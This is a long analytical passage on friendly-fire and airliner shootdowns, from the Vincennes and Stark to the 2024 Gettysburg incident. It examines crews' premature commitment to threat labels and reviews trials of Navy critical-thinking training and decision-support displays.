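After the supervisor's report, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer on the air-defence team, became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. He broke into the team's voice circuit whenever it was free to remind everyone of the approaching aircraft. From about 15 miles out, he reported that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Towards the end he was shouting. The captain's air-defence adviser could have seen the climb on his own console, but he passed the reports on without checking them and testified that he had "no reason to doubt them."

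The investigators asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. The two suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of a scenario unconsciously rejects or distorts information that does not fit. This goes further than freezing, in which a person may see a climb but discount it. On this account, the coordinator perceived or reported a descent that never happened. Similarly, some students in Manzey's space-capsule experiment remembered a normal nitrogen flow that fitted the machine's diagnosis.

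The specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed. The investigators also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have misread his screen and swapped range and altitude, or he may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners took it for altitude.

Errors of memory may have added to the confusion. Several of the crew recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of firing. The airliner passed through that altitude about 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea, so some of those who remembered a descent may have been remembering the falling wreckage.

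More than nine hours after the shootdown, when headquarters already knew that an airliner was overdue in Dubai, the ship's written report still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe also initially told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. Time pressure cannot explain why the errors persisted for hours, though people who had not yet seen the tapes had little reason to doubt the crew.

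### Was the decision on the Vincennes premature?

Waiting for more evidence would have been dangerous if the aircraft was hostile. The aircraft was about 12 miles away when Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, and Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. The ship's own missiles became less effective within ten miles. But a Maverick pilot had to see the target, and the estimated visibility was eight to ten miles. If visibility was similar from the air, an attacker might have needed another 20 to 40 seconds to get close enough to see the ship.

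Checking the altitude would have taken only a moment. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, criticised the air-defence adviser for not doing so and thought that the adviser's last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". This is the strongest evidence of premature commitment in the case, and it shows a failure to look at a screen more than a refusal to wait.

Crowe disagreed about the importance of the altitude. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and he thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the ship's system.

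These senior officers had the same record but disagreed about which errors mattered and about blame. According to a memorandum that the U.S. Department of Defense filed with the inquiry, Crist reported an administrative censure of someone whose name is redacted, and the Defense Secretary ordered him to withdraw it.

Rogers does not seem to have seized on the first answer. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He also had reasons to expect an attack, including intelligence warnings for the holiday weekend and the attack on the Stark. But when someone suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, he seems to have done little beyond raising his hand.

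Some evidence may have been counted twice. In defending the decision, Crowe noted that an "assumed hostile" contact had taken off from a military airfield. But the contact had that label only because it took off from Iran, so the two facts together were hardly stronger evidence than one. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that gave all tracks from Iran that label.

The crew's recent experience also suggested a military aircraft. In the previous month, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. However, ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures are weak evidence about an ordinary departure from Bandar Abbas. The airport had at least six airline departures scheduled that day. Iran had flown one F-14 patrol from there on each of the previous eight days, as well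 as patrols by other fighters.

Poor organisation and equipment explain part of the failure, regardless of any need for closure. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into the adviser's post, where the officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio. This left an inexperienced officer in the post that normally provided a second check. An operator pressed a button 23 times to request a guidance radar before that inexperienced officer completed the steps that allowed it. The ship had also deployed at short notice and missed two exercises designed for the region, though investigators judged its training adequate. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude.

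The warnings also did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was addressing, and the airliner's pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency. Although his silence was weak evidence, the crew treated it as a sign of hostility.

Two sailors on the USS Sides, David Carlson's ship, correctly judged that the aircraft was a regular airline flight. One remembered reporting this to the officer in charge, who did not recall hearing it. This failure to share information is more like what happens in hidden-profile experiments than like one person's stubbornness.

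The 1992 thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* examined organisation and context as an alternative to the usual focus on stress, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. Organisational problems and stress can work together, because a missing second check matters more when the first person to speak is wrong and certain.

### USS Stark: the label "harmless"

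On the evening of 17 May 1987, a US surveillance aircraft warned the frigate Stark about an Iraqi Mirage fighter more than an hour before the fighter's missiles hit the ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, operators on the surveillance aircraft called such flights "strike support general", not "hostile". Iraqi aircraft passed over US warships every day. They had flown 330 anti-shipping missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never hit a US warship.

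The crew had good reason to expect no attack, but not to rule one out. Even if every mission carried the same risk, 330 missions without an attack would be compatible with a risk as high as about one in 110 per mission. A risk of that size justifies holding fire while issuing a radio warning and making other preparations.

The Mirage's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds at 21:02 local time. A minute later, an operator asked Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the control room, for permission to send a warning. "No, wait," he replied. At 21:05 the pilot turned towards the ship from 32.5 miles away, but nobody in the control room noticed. Moncrief noticed the turn at 21:07, when the pilot was already launching the first of two missiles. The first missile hit at 21:09, and the second hit within about 30 seconds.

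According to the inquiry report released by the U.S. Navy (2018), the watch had assumed the fighter would pass no closer than 11 miles and was collecting data for a routine report about it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, Moncrief had been told to expect the fighter within four miles, which should have caused more concern. The crew fired no weapons.

The crew's failure to react to the radar lock-on fits the "everything is O.K." pattern of fixation. The turn the crew missed is weaker evidence of freezing, because people can discount only what they have noticed. Staffing and equipment also contributed. The weapons control officer's post was empty when the attack began, and a technician who operated the fire-control radar had left on personal business. Another operator had switched off an audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily.

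The U.S. Naval Institute also suggests that briefings about the danger of political incidents had encouraged restraint. That would have given the crew a reason to prefer the answer "harmless" even if they had no wish for a definite answer.

Time pressure explains little in this case. The crew had known about the aircraft for an hour, and there was no urgency until the last few minutes. The case shows how people can hold on to an expectation despite contrary evidence, even when they are not in a hurry.

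Three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer Coontz, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that they could use its weapons, loaded a missile on its launcher and armed decoys. The pilot never turned towards them. The crew had prepared for an attack without deciding that one was coming, and the Stark's crew could have done the same.

### Patriot in 2003: a machine's label

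On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, received none and fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about one minute to act.

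The board thought the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power. It also criticised the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had a poor view of the wider air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms.

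The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This supports the view that the crew committed prematurely, though they could not have known that more evidence was coming. Waiting also looks dangerous to a crew whose computer shows a missile heading towards them. The crew seem to have had little contrary evidence to discount, so the case shows reliance on a wrong computer classification more clearly than it shows freezing.

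On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a false ballistic-missile track and an officer ordered the crew to make their launchers ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready. If this account is right, nobody made a final judgment that the target was hostile. The important human decision was the earlier choice of mode, and a remedy aimed at a supervisor's need for closure would have come too late.

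### Flight 752: a radar pointing the wrong way

Early on 8 January 2020, Iranian air defence crews were expecting the US to retaliate for Iran's missile attack on American forces in Iraq. A unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board reported that the unit had failed to realign its radar after moving, which shifted the apparent direction of targets by about 107 degrees. An airliner flying away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the permission the rules required, and fired a second missile about half a minute later. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

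The misaligned radar is enough to explain why the operator first suspected an attack, but an error in direction would not have hidden the aircraft's climb, which is unusual for a cruise missile attacking a ground target. The operator had also heard nothing from his commanders, and without their permission he should not have fired. His decision to fire anyway is consistent with a wish to end the uncertainty, but also with fear that his command centre was already under attack.

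Iran was investigating its own forces, and outsiders could not check all of its account. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but considered Iran's explanation incomplete. It held the Iranian authorities responsible for the conditions that allowed the shootdown, including their decision to leave the airspace open to airliners.

### USS Gettysburg: silence from a broken system

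In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg was helping to defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against drones and missiles fired from Yemen. As the carrier's jets returned from a mission, the cruiser's crew mistook two of them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile missed by one or two aircraft lengths.

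Press accounts differ by about half an hour on the time. Marine Corps Times places the shots at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. on 21 December, apparently in Greenwich time, which would be about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen. The War Zone puts the first hit shortly before 2 a.m. local time. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the date as 22 December, which fits both accounts but does not resolve the difference.

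According to Marine Corps Times, the jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. It remains unclear whether a person or the software first identified the jets as missiles, partly because the Navy redacted much of the inquiry report.

The systems that should have corrected the mistake were unreliable. The ship's IFF and Link 16, a data link that friendly forces use to share their positions, had both failed repeatedly. The War Zone reports that the watch did not know the IFF was not working.

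This mattered because a missing IFF reply is weak evidence of a threat if the ship's equipment is broken. Suppose, with invented figures, that a track has a 10 per cent chance of being a missile, that a missile never answers IFF, and that a friendly jet fails to answer a working system 5 per cent of the time. If the system is known to work, a missing reply raises the chance of a missile to 69 per cent. If there is an even chance that the system is broken and would show no reply from any aircraft, a missing reply raises it only to 17 per cent. In this example, a crew that wrongly trusted the system would be far too confident that the track was a missile, even if it had ignored no evidence.

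The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports other difficulties aboard the Gettysburg. The watch did not understand the plan for the jets' return and was changing shifts, and a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, so its crew had had little chance to practise with the other ships.

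The investigators still blamed the captain's decision, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent" and judged wrong given all the information available to him. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology.

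These findings support premature commitment to the extent that the captain could have gotten better information before firing. There is less evidence of freezing, because the two shots came within about a minute, which left little time for new evidence to change the crew's minds. Marine Corps Times reports that someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. He may have held on to the belief that the targets were missiles, or may not have known who was firing at what. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

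The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and officials told The War Zone that it had spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. Better software would not have been enough if the captain had simply been too eager for an answer. The Navy also retrained crews, which it would have had less reason to do if the software had been the only problem.

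### Two incidents from 2026

In March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members had ejected safely. There appear to be no published findings on who or what first identified the jets as hostile, so it is not yet clear whether the mistake came from early commitment to a threat hypothesis or from a failure of identification.

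The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a poor test of whether people commit to a threat hypothesis too early when they have only seconds to decide. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, all of which could have affected the choice of target well before the attack. The Pentagon had released no findings by late November, so the public does not know how long anyone had to judge the target or what they believed about it.

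### The limits of incident evidence

Hindsight makes some cues look more decisive than they were. In the Vincennes case, the aircraft's climb stands out because everyone now knows it was an airliner. If it had attacked from 13,000 feet, investigators might have asked why the crew had let a climb reassure them. Witnesses' memories may also change once they learn the outcome.

Inquiries also usually follow disasters. Suppose that crews accept the first label in 9,000 of 10,000 encounters and keep checking in the other 1,000, and that one encounter in 1,000 ends in a wrongful shootdown in both groups. Nine of the ten shootdowns would follow early acceptance, even though it had not increased the risk. The earlier study of Aegis incidents found that officers usually rely on quick recognition, so this habit should appear in most disasters whether or not it causes them.

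To find out whether it does, researchers would need to know how often fast decisions turn out well, but there are only partial counts. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said that the Truman's group shot down two real cruise missiles and two drones around the time of the Gettysburg incident. A Pentagon task force reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended in 2003. These figures leave out the friendly and civilian aircraft that crews correctly spared and do not show whether the correct decisions were slower or more careful than the mistaken ones.

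No one measured these crews' need for closure. Someone who fires quickly may crave certainty, fear death, trust a faulty display or follow an order, and all four can produce the same record. On the Vincennes, time pressure, danger and workload all rose together, so the inquiry cannot show which of them affected the crew's judgment. Even the most detailed recording can show only that the altitude was on an officer's screen, not whether the officer overlooked it or saw it and refused to believe it.

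## Trials of training against premature commitment

The Vincennes crew's own screens showed the altitude that contradicted their belief, which suggests that better training might teach crews to look for such evidence. The US Navy pursued that idea, among others, in its TADMUS programme. It started the programme after a congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress might have contributed to the shootdown (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*).

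Navy laboratories in San Diego and Orlando, which shared the work, needed a realistic control room for experiments, so they adapted a simulator used to train crews to hunt submarines. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) describes the resulting simulator, DEFTT. Six networked computers simulated the main posts on an Aegis cruiser. Researchers could script up to 150 ships and aircraft, play the people a crew might call by radio, and replay a run afterwards.

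TADMUS also produced a new display for commanders and several kinds of training. Some courses gave crews practice in routine skills to free their attention for harder decisions, while others taught them to pass information to the right person. The course that deals most directly with premature commitment teaches officers to question their own judgment of an aircraft's intent. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) tested it in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*.

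### Recognising first, then checking

Cohen and colleagues based the course on interviews with naval officers about nine real incidents in which they had to decide whether to fire on a contact of unknown intent. The officers usually began by recognising a pattern. A fast, low aircraft that appears suddenly from an unfriendly country looks like an attacker, and an experienced officer sees this at once. In the researchers' recognition/metacognition model, a skilled officer then examines that first answer for three kinds of fault:

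| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap | The aircraft's speed shows that it is military, but not whether it means to attack. |
| Conflict | Its heading suggests an attack, but its low speed suggests a routine patrol. |
| Unreliable assumption | Its turn towards the ship suggests an attack, but it may be too far away to have detected the ship. |

The officer can repair a fault by collecting more data, recalling something relevant or changing an assumption. One repair may expose another fault. For example, an officer who fills a gap by assuming that the pilot knows the ship's position may then notice that the aircraft is not heading straight for the ship. The officer keeps checking until satisfied or until further delay becomes too dangerous.

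This is a model of skill, not of motive, which is the subject of need-for-closure theory. An officer could know how to look for faults but fail to do so out of eagerness for an answer. The trials did not measure the need for closure, so they cannot show whether the course reduced it.

Cohen and colleagues also reject the idea that officers should think in probabilities. They argue that nobody can picture or plan for an aircraft that is 70 per cent hostile, so an officer needs one coherent account of the situation and a clear idea of its weak points. That may be a better description of how officers think, but an officer still needs some sense of how likely the account is before deciding to fire.

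### The aircraft in the Gulf of Sidra

The course teaches this checking as a cycle called STEP: build a story, test it, evaluate it and plan for the possibility that it is wrong. One of its examples is an aircraft that appeared on radar near a US ship in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. The aircraft was heading for the ship at a speed that suggested it was military, and it did not answer a radio warning. After two miles it began to circle.

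The ship's tactical action officer, who shares the main combat decisions with the captain, suspected an attack. He supposed that a Libyan pilot had stayed low after take-off and turned straight for the ship, hoping to strike before the crew was ready. Libya had a motive because it claimed the gulf as its own waters.

The officer tested the story by comparing it with what the aircraft had done. An attacker should have kept coming, but this aircraft had stopped to circle and was emitting no radar signals. He explained both facts by assuming that the pilot's radar had broken. But when he evaluated the revised story, it looked weak, because an attacker with no radar was unlikely to circle in plain view.

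The captain then tried a different story, in which the aircraft was American, its radio was off or broken, and the pilot was flying the triangular path that identified a returning friendly aircraft. The path did not look much like a triangle, so the captain had to assume that the pilot was doing "a spectacularly lousy job", which he found easier to believe. In case he was wrong, he kept watch on the aircraft and readied the ship's weapons. The aircraft turned out to be friendly.

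Cohen and colleagues avoid probabilities, but the comparison can be made with them. Suppose the officers thought an attack 60 per cent likely before the aircraft began to circle. Both stories need broken equipment, so if the two failures are equally common, they favour neither story. If one friendly pilot in ten would fly the triangle that badly, and one attacker in 100 would circle in plain view without a radar, the chance of an attack falls to 13 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that finding an assumption that would save a story proves little, so the officers had to compare the assumptions behind both.

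Patching a story to explain conflicting cues can look much like freezing on it. Cohen and colleagues tell officers not to drop a threat hypothesis just because one cue contradicts it, since no story fits every cue in a confusing situation. They compare explaining away each cue to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. They give no rule for when an officer has explained away too much, so the protection against freezing comes mainly from having to build a rival story.

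The course also teaches officers that a complete story of an attack should explain why the enemy would want to attack now, why it chose this ship and this type of aircraft, and how the pilot found the target. In the interviews, less experienced officers often considered only speed, altitude, range and heading. In the example of the aircraft 60 miles away, those cues fit an attack fairly well. Asking how the pilot found the ship would lead the supervisor to check the aircraft's radar and notice that it was a civil weather radar.

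### The crystal ball

Asking officers how sure they are does not help much, because people tend to be overconfident. The course uses an exercise instead. The instructor tells the class that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be false, although everything they observed is true, and asks how that could be. When someone offers an explanation, the instructor says the crystal ball has ruled that out too and asks for another.

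In one exercise, based on a real incident, two Iranian F-4 fighters circle over their airfield in daylight. The circles widen until a US cruiser is within range of their weapons, and each time the fighters point towards the cruiser, they lock a fire-control radar on to it. Circling in full view does not look like an attack, but when officers are told that the fighters are hostile, they suggest that the fighters may be distracting the cruiser, waiting for other aircraft or preparing to fire from a distance. Officers suggest a radar test, a broken radio or harassment when told that the fighters are not hostile.

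The captain in the real incident noted that the radar lock already met the conditions for firing under his rules of engagement. He concluded that the pilots meant to harass him, held his fire and put the ship's defences on high alert.

The exercise is most useful when it produces explanations that the crew can check. In another incident, an aircraft was flying low and slowly from the direction of Iran towards a US cruiser, without answering IFF. Only its speed did not fit an attack. The air-defence officer made himself think of reasons an attacker might fly slowly. A pilot searching for the ship by eye would not fly in a straight line, one who already knew where it was would head directly for it, and one searching by radar would emit signals that the ship would detect. The only explanation left was that the pilot planned to fire blind, which seemed far-fetched. The officer waited and pointed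 a fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The pilot immediately switched on his transponder, which gave a friendly reply.

Thinking of alternatives should reduce the false confidence that comes from considering only one explanation. But an imaginative class can think of half a dozen explanations for almost anything, and having many doesn't show which is right. Van den Bosch and van Ingen describe a Dutch version of the course in *Betere commandovoering door training in kritisch denken* (Better command through training in critical thinking). They warn that the method cannot guarantee that anyone will think of the right explanation. Their example is an airliner that leaves its route because hijackers intend to fly it into the World Trade Center, an explanation many people would have dismissed as implausible before 2001.

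### When to stop checking

Officers can't go through this exercise for every track, so the course includes a "quick test". Under this test, they should act at once unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual or does not quite fit a known pattern. This is a rough version of the cost-of-delay formula, but it leaves out an important factor, whether any evidence the crew could get in time would change the decision.

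In the interviews, experienced officers also seemed to estimate the available time differently. Less experienced officers were ready to shoot as soon as the ship came within the official range of the aircraft's weapons. Experienced ones asked how close that enemy had come before firing in the past, whether the pilot could see the ship, and what he would have to do before launching. In the running example, if the enemy's pilots had never fired from more than 18 miles away, although their missile could reach 25, the crew might allow itself a sixth minute. This is a gamble, because a pilot may do something none of his colleagues has done before.

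Experienced officers made waiting safer by deciding in advance which action by the aircraft would make them fire. They also thought more about the long-term consequences of a mistake, including an international incident and damage to their own careers, so the skill the course teaches involves some fear of blame.

### Two trials with American officers

Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. In the first trial, at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Rhode Island, 40 naval officers had 90 minutes of training. Another 20 heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed difficult problems in their own jobs. The sessions and the tests before and after them were all held on one day, and the officers were visibly tired by the end.

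The second trial, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, had 35 officers and no control group. Only about half were from the Navy. They had four hours of training, including practice on the DEFTT simulator, spread over two weeks.

In the tests, each officer watched a simulated scenario alone. The researchers paused it three times and asked what the intent of a particular track was, what else it might be, what evidence conflicted with a given assessment, and what the officer would do. The table compares trained officers with controls in the first trial, and the same officers before and after training in the second. All figures except agreement with the expert are averages per pause.

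| Measure | First trial, controls | First trial, trained | Second trial, before | Second trial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting items noticed | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations of the conflict | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Alternative assessments | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Agreement with an expert, in the scenario that showed a gain | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

In the first trial, the differences in explanations and alternative assessments were not statistically significant. In the second trial, all the gains were significant, except that agreement with the expert rose significantly at only one of the three pauses.

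The officers in the second trial did not seem to be padding their answers. An expert who did not know which answers came after training rated the arguments from before training at 5.3 out of 10 and those from after it at 5.4. The share of arguments about speed, altitude, range and heading fell from 61 to 51 per cent, as officers paid more attention to motives, capabilities and how the aircraft could have found the ship.

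Trained officers noticed more contrary evidence but were no less confident. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between an officer's ratings of the two most likely assessments. This gap was about 13 per cent wider among trained officers in the first trial and grew by 20 per cent in the second, though neither difference was statistically significant. Need-for-closure theory links confidence to having few alternatives in mind, but these officers listed more alternatives and were at least as confident. Perhaps comparing the stories gave them better reasons for choosing one. It is unclear whether their confidence was justified, because the researchers did not report whether the most confident officers were right.

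### How far to trust the gains

Accuracy was measured as agreement with one expert, a retired naval officer who had designed the scenarios. In each trial, agreement with him improved in only one of the two scenarios. In the first trial, the statistics for the scenario that showed improvement imply that about 30 officers took it as their final test. If the groups were equal in size, the control group's figure of 43 per cent comes from only about ten officers.

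In that scenario, an approaching aircraft might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Controls were more inclined to call it hostile, whereas trained officers, like the expert, were more inclined to offer help. The training may have improved their judgment, or it may have made them readier to believe innocent explanations in general, which would protect airliners but put ships at greater risk. Distinguishing the two would have required a matching scenario in which the rescue really was a cover.

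Cohen and colleagues also measured disagreement among officers, using a statistic that is zero when everyone gives the same answer. They report that training lowered it by 41 per cent in the second trial, but the fall from 0.31 to 0.22 is 29 per cent. They divided the difference by the lower number. They made the same error in the first trial, where they report a fall of 13 per cent as 14. Their summary table also gives a 217 per cent increase in contingency planning, but the share of officers who made such plans rose from 6 to 13 per cent, which is an increase of 117 per cent. These errors do not change the direction of the results. Even with correct arithmetic, agreement would be a doubtful measure of accuracy, since people who take the same course may learn to make the same mistake.

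The researchers deliberately wrote questions that prompted officers to use the skills the course taught, so that trained officers would not do better merely because they knew what the researchers were looking for. The trials therefore show how well officers can find contrary evidence when somebody asks for it, which nobody did on the Vincennes. The scenario also stopped while the officers wrote, so thinking for longer carried no danger, and the trials did not show whether anyone could apply the quick test as an aircraft approached.

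Officers could say what they would do but could not fire, turn the ship or question the aircraft. The first trial's final test came on the day of the training and the second's within two weeks, so it is unknown how long the habits lasted. The second trial's gains are especially hard to interpret because many of its officers had never worked in a ship's control room, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

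### The Army and Dutch trials

An Army version of the course also addressed the opposite mistake. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) reports a trial in which 29 officers had 90 minutes of training and eight served as controls. They read about an invasion of an island and rated their agreement with an assessment of the enemy's plans, then rated it again after an update.

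Officers tended to cling to the assessment on some problems and to abandon it too readily on others. Training moderated both tendencies on selected problems. If that result is sound, the course does more than make people doubtful, since greater doubt alone would have made officers abandon the assessment even more readily. It would suit the diagnostic vagabonds in Rudolph's operating theatre as well as the doctors who fixated. But there were only eight controls, and selecting particular problems makes it easier to find a chance pattern. Trained officers did not give significantly more arguments than controls, though a larger share of theirs was relevant to the question.

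Helsdingen (2008), in *Training Complex Judgment*, criticised the earlier American studies for comparing trained officers with people who had received no equivalent instruction or practice. Her two Dutch field studies made a fairer comparison because both groups worked through the same scenarios and received feedback. Instructors told the control group whether its decisions were right, and asked the other group questions such as what else could explain the observations. Each study had 16 officers, in eight pairs matched for experience.

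The first study used paper exercises in ground-based air defence. On the final test, trained officers made better contingency plans than untrained officers, with median grades of 4.5 and 1.5 out of 10. Their handling of information, arguments and actions were not significantly better. The graders knew which officers had received the training, so bias may explain part of the improvement in contingency plans.

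The second study took place in a realistic naval simulator, and the graders knew nothing about the method. On a test that resembled the practice scenarios, the training made no significant difference to any of six measures. On a test with a new political setting and different kinds of events, trained officers did better on four:

| Measure, on a scale of 1 to 4 | Control median | Trained median |
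|---|---|---|
| Handling information | 3 | 3.5 |
| Argument | 2 | 3 |
| Managing time | 1.5 | 3 |
| Teamwork | 3 | 3.5 |

The improvement in time management is the best evidence that officers can learn something like the quick test, because that grade covered awareness of deadlines and knowing when to think for longer. It makes sense that the method helped only with unfamiliar problems, since recognition is often enough for familiar ones.

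However, the officers' actions, which determine whether an airliner survives, were not significantly better on either test. The graders also relied on what officers said as they thought aloud. Officers who had spent days explaining their reasoning to an instructor may have become better at explaining it without reasoning any better.

*The effects of critical thinking instruction* (Helsdingen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2010), the published version of the research, reports that the instruction in the second study improved both the process and the outcomes of decisions. The thesis supports the claim about process more clearly than the claim about outcomes, because the effects on its two outcome measures, the quality of actions and of contingency plans, did not reach statistical significance.

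These disagreements are partly about what to measure. The US Army Research Institute gathered specialists in December 2000, and *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battle Command* (Riedel, Morath and McGonigle, 2001) reports little consensus among them on how far leaders can be trained to think critically or how to measure the result.

### Putting the contrary evidence on the screen

Training relies on people remembering to look for contrary evidence, but a display can show it to them. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the display that TADMUS developed. A graph showed how a track's altitude and range had changed, so officers no longer had to remember earlier readings. A chart showed which warnings and defensive steps were due. Another panel gave the system's assessment of the track, such as "threat", with the evidence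 for and against it and the assumptions needed to accept it.

The last panel is close to the remedy that the experiments on machine advice did not test. A 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin, cited by Hutchins and colleagues, gave some reason to expect it to work. Army intelligence analysts in that study showed less confirmation bias when their displays made clear how uncertain the enemy's positions were. The designers also showed officers the reasons for an action instead of just telling them to "engage", because people who get only a command have to work backwards to find out whether it makes sense.

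Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight experienced command teams, each of which ran two scenarios with it and two without. With the display, teams identified more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. They were more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings as before and spent less time asking one another for basic facts. Comparing each team with itself makes the result more convincing than that of a before-and-after trial.

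The test does not show that listing contrary evidence prevents premature commitment. The researchers could not measure each panel's effect separately, and the officers mostly used panels suited to quick decisions, such as the altitude graph. The officers said the list of evidence helped when a track was ambiguous and they had time to read it. But the results cover how well the teams found threats and defended against them in time, not how many harmless aircraft they wrongly attacked. The display may therefore have done more to help crews stop a real attack, which the Stark failed to do, than to keep them from shooting down a harmless aircraft, as the Vincennes did.

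The officers also wanted to be able to overrule the system's threat assessments. This would let a supervisor correct a false "hostile" label, but it would also let a supervisor who had already committed to "hostile" overrule a correct "harmless" label.

The programme's last experiment was to combine the display with training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. Teaching every TADMUS course would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they cut the training to five and a half hours, including a computer-based course adapted from Cohen and colleagues' work. Their 1999 paper reports that four teams had taken part. The design could show whether the display and training together helped, but not how much of any benefit came from the training,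 although five earlier teams had tried the display alone.

### Training people to question a label

In Cohen and colleagues' trials, almost every track on the simulator carried the symbol for "unknown", so the officers were questioning their own first impressions. The trials did not test whether the same habits would help when a machine had already labelled a track "hostile". But the researchers began work on a related course that taught helicopter crews to vary how closely they checked a computer's advice according to its reliability, the stakes and the time available.

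The crystal ball technique would be easy to adapt. An instructor could say that the system is working properly but its label is wrong, and ask what could have produced the error. In the running example, the answer would be an airliner with a broken transponder, which would prompt the supervisor to look for evidence that the system had not already used.

The Navy could test this while retraining crews after the Gettysburg shootdown. Instructors could give some crews the exercise and others the same amount of ordinary practice, then run both groups through simulated approaches in which the system mislabels some airliners as hostile and some attackers as harmless. The simulations would have to run in real time and allow the crews to fire. If the trained crews shot down fewer airliners but let more attackers through, the training would only have made them more reluctant to shoot.
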